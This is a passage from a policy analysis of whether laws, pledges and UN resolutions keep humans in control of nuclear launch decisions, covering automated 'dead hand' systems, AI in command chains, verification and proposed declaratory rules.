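A government that wanted a dead hand could therefore comply with Slotkin's bill by building one without AI. This cruder system would be unable to interpret ambiguous evidence, which AI might do well, and a broken cable would be more likely to cause a false alarm. A ban limited to AI could lead designers to build the more dangerous version.

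Two further cases show why the choice between "decision" and "execution" matters. In the first, contact with the leadership is lost, and AI analyzes the warning data, concludes that the country is under attack, and closes a switch. Ordinary electronics then send the order and fire the missiles. An official could tell Slotkin that AI had no part in the *execution*. The Coons–Reed ban applies much more clearly to this case, because AI judged that it was time for nuclear war.

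In the second case, the president is alive, informed and on the telephone, and orders a strike. AI turns the order into a message, checks the codes and fires the missiles without crews. This satisfies Coons and Reed, because a human made the decision, but it would violate Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bans and is contrary to section 1638. Vaddi imagines future weapons that raise the same problem, because they would find and destroy nuclear targets on their own after the president had approved the strike. Slotkin's ban covers them because it includes the word "detonating", but a ban on automated decisions probably doesn't.

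Combining the bills to forbid both autonomy and AI at both stages would go too far, because much of the execution of a launch is already automatic, including the guidance that steers a missile after it leaves the silo. Section 1638 requires human actions to be present and leaves machines free to do the rest. If Congress extended that principle to every technology and made it binding, the law would prohibit a timer but still allow a guidance computer.

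Even that rule could not guarantee human judgment. An officer who turns a key whenever a light comes on performs a positive human action, which satisfies section 1638. Under the Coons–Reed wording, one could at least argue that the officer has not made the decision. A government could keep an automatic "dead hand" launch system and still comply with most of these texts by having an officer turn a key when the system signals.

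### Are such bans worth passing?

The United States has promised several times to keep a human in the loop, but those promises come from the executive branch, which can withdraw them. The Biden administration's 2024 framework on AI, for example, presumably lapsed when President Trump rescinded the memorandum behind it. This is the best reply to officials who would call a ban redundant. A law that forbids something nobody plans to do also has few drawbacks.

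A more worrying version of this objection is that a narrow law could weaken a broad policy. The 2022 American promise covers all automation, before and after the decision. If Congress banned only AI, or only automated decisions, an official could later argue that lawmakers had considered the question and chosen not to ban the rest. Congress could answer this argument by adding a sentence stating that the ban does not permit any other form of automatic launch, but neither Slotkin nor Coons and Reed included one.

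Several of the drafts are vague. "Decision" might cover a fuze or a satellite, "select" might cover a planner's spreadsheet, and people have argued over "meaningful human control" for years. But each term also has clear cases, such as software that starts a war on its own. Drafters could reduce the doubt by listing the steps that need a person, such as authorizing the strike, sending the order and turning the keys. Congress could put the secret details in a classified annex.

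The most serious objection would be that the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, so Congress may not dictate how the president prepares for retaliation. But Congress also has strong powers here, since it pays for the forces and the Constitution lets it make rules for governing them. Slotkin's bill is addressed to the Defense Department and the Coons–Reed ban to its secretary, not to the president. Under either, a president could still order a launch at any moment, against anyone's advice.

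A president would lose the option of arming a machine and leaving it to act. Someone who thinks that only a certain, automatic response will deter a decapitation strike would consider that a real loss, and would add that an enemy learns from a public ban that the option is gone. But every one of these texts still allows a president to authorize a commander in advance to act if contact with Washington is lost, as Eisenhower did, or to leave sealed orders, as long as AI stays out of the prohibited steps.

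## What holds governments to these pledges

A government's own pledge on human control is only a political commitment. No court can enforce it, no inspector checks it, and the next government can drop it without notice. In Lima, Jake Sullivan could not promise that the next American president would stand by what Biden and Xi had just affirmed. Congress, however, can bind later presidents by law.

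Turning the pledges into a treaty might help less than expected. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was legally binding and allowed inspections. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that it still expired in February 2026.

### What a promise can do without legal force

A government that breaks a public promise gives its critics something to quote and its rivals an excuse to do the same. These effects are hard to measure, but the Trump administration's record suggests that the promise of human control is somewhat durable. The administration rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI in national security, and the United States told a UN committee that it would reject any UN effort "to assert control over AI". Yet on 31 October 2025 it joined Britain and France in repeating the three countries' 2022 promise of human control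 and involvement, in a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) that a French diplomat read out at the United Nations.

The American report to the 2026 treaty conference left out the words "all actions critical", but this probably does not reflect a change of policy, because the same administration had used those words in that statement about half a year earlier.

A skeptic would answer that the United States can easily repeat the promise because it doesn't have to give up anything it wants. American officials have shown no wish for a dead hand, so nobody knows whether a government that wanted one would keep the promise.

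Promises can also shape planning and procurement. If policy requires a person to turn a key, officers can write that step into their requirements, contractors can design the equipment around it, and crews can train for it. An official who later wanted to remove the person would have to pay for a redesign and explain why to colleagues. This matters more now because the United States is replacing much of its command network. Legislators can also cite promises in bills, as the sponsors of the 2023 bill in Congress did when they quoted the posture review in their findings.

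These pressures have two weaknesses. A government's reputation suffers only if people find out that it broke its pledge. President Johnson denied in 1964 that commanders had advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and historians were still obtaining the first of Eisenhower's instructions in 2001. The damage also tends to come late, while a leader in a crisis may care mostly about the next few hours.

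### Russia and the other absentees

Russia is the most important state without a clear promise. In January, *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) contrasted it with the four governments that had made some public commitment. A few months later, Russia told the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs. This is a claim about current practice, which Russia could change without breaking a promise.

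| State | Public position on human control | Vote on the 2025 UN resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Says human involvement plays "a decisive role", but has not promised to keep it | Against |
| India | Says decisions "will remain under human control" | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Endorsed the 2024 Seoul blueprint, which contains the nuclear clause | Abstained |
| North Korea | No known pledge, and a law that provides for "automatic" retaliation | Against |
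| Israel | No known pledge | Against |

India has come closest to making a promise. Pakistan's commitment is weaker because the Seoul blueprint places few demands on the countries that endorse it. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily explain in public how it would control them.

North Korea has come close to promising the opposite. Its September 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. "Automatically" might mean that a machine would launch the strike, or it might mean that officers would act on orders they already have. The strict reading of human control would exclude the machine but allow the officers. In either case, the law is meant to convince an enemy that killing Kim Jong Un would not prevent retaliation, and a promise to wait for a living leader's decision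 would undermine that.

### The General Assembly's demand

In 2025, Mexico submitted a draft resolution to the United Nations on AI in nuclear command systems. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Arms Control Today. The full General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) lists six as voting against (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) and three as abstaining (China, India and Pakistan).

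In paragraph 1 of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, "including" those that use AI. The word "including" means that the demand also covers systems without AI, such as a dead-man design built from a timer and a relay. The demand applies to the whole system, not just to the decision, so an automatic launch after a cut cable would be hard to defend, because nobody could control or oversee the system during the last hour.

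Paragraph 2 is narrower. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies under which command systems that use AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. This does not cover automatic launch systems without AI. A president who activated a system that uses AI could argue that the president had initiated the decision and the software had only carried it out. The paragraph may also be addressed only to Russia, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty uses "nuclear-weapon states" to mean the five recognized powers, and Russia was the only one of those without a pledge.

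General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and Mexico's representative stressed that this one set up no new mechanism and would cost nothing. It therefore posed little practical risk to the governments that voted against it.

The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution and complained that it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. This complaint had some basis, because the only benefits the resolution mentions concern disarmament, such as better verification. But other states made much the same complaint without voting no. Australia wanted more balance but voted in favor, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-made record. Japan abstained, citing the balance between risks and opportunities. So the lack of balance probably does not fully explain the three votes against.

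Hostility to UN rules on AI may explain the American vote. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, the United Nations reported. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, under Biden. Britain and France did not oppose the broader resolution, so their objection seems to have been specific to nuclear weapons.

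Russia's delegate said that nuclear uses of AI belong in a wider discussion of strategic stability, mainly among the states that have nuclear weapons. He also called the resolution premature because states have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, and argued that any declaration made before they agree will be open to conflicting interpretations.

Russia has a point about definitions, because a government could accept most of the existing pledges and still argue that a decision made in advance counts as human control. But the same argument would apply equally to Russia's own statement that human involvement plays a decisive role, and agreeing on definitions usually requires the kind of discussion that Mexico was proposing. Switzerland voted for the resolution but made a related criticism, that the text did not consider what is specific to human control of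 *nuclear* weapons (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). For example, the text did not address silence after a decapitation strike.

India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea did not explain this vote at the committee's meeting on 30 October, though all four explained other votes there. China's abstention is harder to understand, since the Assembly had quoted the Lima statement with approval. The Assembly described it as made "in the context of" military AI, which supports the narrower view that Biden and Xi were talking only about AI.

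The Assembly also put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. As of early December, no text or vote from that session appears to be public.

Governments had another chance to agree on a single wording at the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in spring 2026, but the American, French and Russian statements there all differed. Even an agreement there could not have committed every nuclear power, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and North Korea says it has left.

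States that want to abolish nuclear weapons have continued to press the nuclear-armed states. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to ensure human control, and warned about AI and other new technologies in command systems. The Associated Press reported that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. Melissa Parke, a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons, argued that it had influenced them anyway, citing Britain's new inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and France's recent expansion of compensation for test victims. Even if she is right, it is easier for a state to compensate victims than to change how it would retaliate.

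### Why a government might defect

A nuclear threat is often hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can win because swerving is no longer possible. Arming an automatic launch system might make a nuclear threat believable in the same way. Other risky steps, such as giving commanders authority to launch, still leave the decision to a person, who might decide against it, whereas a computer would not take into account that a launch is suicidal unless someone had programmed it to.

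They tested the idea with a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft. Western intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

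The participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, which measures how credible they found the threat. They also said whether they would support crossing it, which measures whether the threat makes people back down.

| | First public sample | Second public sample | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and date | 800, September 2023 | About 1,060, February 2024 | 117, October 2024 |
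| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on credibility | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | None; about 39% in both versions |
| Effect on support for crossing the line | Lower; strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Effect on expected risk of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant effect |

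Participants in the first sample read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this statement from later versions because it might have exaggerated the effect and because a real system might let someone override the computer. The effect on credibility remained among the public, but the effect on backing down was no longer statistically significant.

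The politicians are the most puzzling group. They were less willing to resist the automated threat even though they found it no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Politicians might also find it easier to justify to voters why they backed down if the automated threat was unprecedented. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses made after the result was known. The original theory was that automation makes a threat more credible and that credibility makes people back down. Only the first sample clearly shows both steps.

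The experiment has other limits. People answering a survey are not leaders in a crisis, and all the participants were British. Few politicians took part, and each saw both versions, which may have drawn attention to the difference. The intelligence agencies' confirmation removed most of the doubt a real government would have about whether Putin was bluffing. Automation also did not make resistance collapse, since between 42% and 47% of people in the first sample supported crossing the line under either kind of threat. Nobody tested what would happen if Russia had previously promised to keep humans in control.

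Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to provoke a backlash, with more people seeing Russia as a threat and wanting higher military spending, but neither rose significantly in the public samples. They attribute this partly to how much any Russian nuclear threat already alarmed people, which left little room for an increase. Still, the result suggests that automating a threat might harm foreign opinion of a government less than supporters of the pledges would hope.

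The system in the experiment differs slightly from a dead-man design because it responds to NATO's actions rather than to silence. But it would work as a threat only if the enemy knew, or at least suspected, that it was on. A government that had promised human control would therefore have to break its promise more or less openly. That would have worse consequences for the government than if it had never made the pledge, but it could also make the threat more convincing, because a leader willing to accept those consequences looks serious.

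AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch to machines, and that the greater danger is people starting a nuclear war because of arms racing, miscalculation or the speed of machines. The claim about delegation has some historical support. Eisenhower disliked giving launch authority even to a handful of commanders, and the Soviet Union apparently never ran Perimeter in automatic mode. Schwartz and Horowitz also concede that leaders may hate to lose personal control. This reluctance probably restrains governments more than any pledge does. It is weakest in a leader who expects to be killed in the first minutes of a war and would therefore soon lose control anyway.

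### What outsiders could check

Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show how a computer program will respond if a communications line fails or what secret orders an officer has. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's nuclear weapons.

Even a visit to a command bunker would do little to verify a pledge. An inspector could see an officer, a warning light and a key, but might miss a wire that bypassed the key. Engineers could also change the software the next day. A government would have good reason to refuse a more thorough inspection, because revealing its contingency plans for a leader's death would show an enemy where a decapitation strike could succeed.

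A more realistic goal is to make false statements harder to maintain and honest mistakes easier to find. Declarations are the cheapest way to start, and they would be more useful if governments answered specific questions:

- Can any nuclear weapon launch without a human act after contact with the leadership is lost?
- Does any countdown end in a launch unless someone cancels it?
- If no leader can be reached, may anyone else order a launch?

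A government could answer "no" to the first two questions without revealing much about its war plans. The third is more sensitive, but a partial answer is possible. Britain, for example, acknowledges the letters of last resort but keeps their contents secret. A false answer to a precise question is also riskier than a vague promise, because any official who knows the system would know it was a lie.

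Governments could also describe their procedures in general terms, for example by stating how many people must act to launch a missile and whether the equipment physically prevents a launch without them. Rivals could compare this description with what they learn from exercises, defectors and intelligence, although the description itself would not prove anything.

A fail-safe review goes further by having a government examine its own weapons, warning systems and command network for ways an accident, mistake or unauthorized act could lead to nuclear use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has called these reviews critical as AI enters nuclear systems. Reviewers can see secrets that no foreign inspector would, so they could test a pledge directly. In an exercise, they could cut the link to the president, let every countdown expire and check whether any launch equipment responds.

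The reviewers could also catch an unintended breach, such as a contractor automating a step without knowing that the policy requires a person there. However, other governments would see only what the reviewing state chose to publish, and officers reviewing their own command might be too lenient. A fail-safe review is probably the best tool available to a government that means to keep its promise, but it cannot expose a government that is determined to cheat.

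The Arms Control Association's article on the nuclear balance proposes that military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and how they reduce the risks. Independent auditors would then check whether the officials were following best practice. These reports and audits would be most valuable at the informing stage, where AI is already being introduced and the official promises are least precise. The auditors would presumably have to come from the same country and hold security clearances. They should also examine ordinary automation, since a report confined to AI would omit a dead-man timer.

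The same article recommends that states abandon postures that call for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time and reduce the danger of a false alarm. But a decision to wait also led the Soviet command to its dead-hand approach. A state that gives up prompt retaliation should therefore also say who could order a launch later. Otherwise, it may have a stronger motive to build a dead-man system.

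A second article, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. That is the right aim, but it may be easier to start with each country reviewing its own system, which it can do now, and then comparing methods with the others. Rivals will struggle to agree on safeguards that neither can inspect in the other's system. American and Chinese experts could, for instance, explain how they would test for an unintended automatic launch without disclosing their results.

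Russia could join such a discussion without abandoning its stated position that nuclear-armed states should discuss these matters mainly among themselves. The regular talks among the five recognized nuclear powers would meet that condition. They exclude the other four nuclear-armed states, so North Korea's law would need separate attention.

### Wording that excludes silence

None of the official promises mentions silence. A government that wanted to rule it out as a ground for launch could adopt four short rules:

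1. We will launch a nuclear weapon only if a person with the authority to do so decides on the launch *after* the event that prompts it, and people then carry out that decision.
2. No lost link, missing message or expired deadline will launch a weapon or take the place of that decision.
3. Anyone who orders a launch after losing contact with the leadership must be free not to, and must have evidence of an attack besides the silence.
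4. These rules apply to all equipment, with or without AI, in peace and in war.

Because rule 1 uses the word "after", a government can't argue that the president made the decision when arming the system. Rule 2 excludes both automatic launch and launch that goes ahead unless someone vetoes it in time. Rule 4 prevents timers and relays from being used as a loophole. The other rules don't apply to missile guidance or warhead fuzes, because those work after launch. Authority to launch can still pass to an officer when leaders fall silent, provided that officer has a real choice.

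The rules cover only what a government does, so Russia could accept them and keep equipment that can run automatically, as long as it never used that mode. Drafters could add a promise not to possess such equipment, but this would be harder to negotiate and no easier to check.

Sealed orders are the most difficult case, and the result depends on what the letter tells the commander to do.

| Instruction in the letter | Under the four rules | Under a softer version that requires only a human act and evidence of an attack |
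|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | Ruled out, because the leader decided beforehand and the commander has no choice | Allowed with evidence of an attack |
| Use your own judgment | Allowed with evidence of an attack | Allowed with evidence of an attack |
| Do not retaliate | Allowed, since nothing launches | Allowed |
| Join an allied navy | Allowed, but any later launch must meet the rules | Allowed on the same condition |

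The requirement for other evidence could be hard to meet on a submarine. A British commander reportedly checks, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. If Radio 4 is silent too, that helps to rule out a fault in the navy's own radio link, but a fault in the submarine's receivers could cause both silences. Under rule 3, the commander would need more direct evidence, such as an ally's report of nuclear explosions.

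Britain might prefer the softer version because it could keep all its present options. The full version would move the decision from a prime minister to a naval officer, which fits badly with the British promise of *political* control at all times. A prime minister could reduce that conflict by permitting the commander to retaliate instead of ordering it. The commander could then fire at a named attacker if there were good evidence that it had destroyed the country, but could also decide not to. Because the letters are secret, an enemy planning an attack could not tell whether the one in the safe gave an order or a permission.
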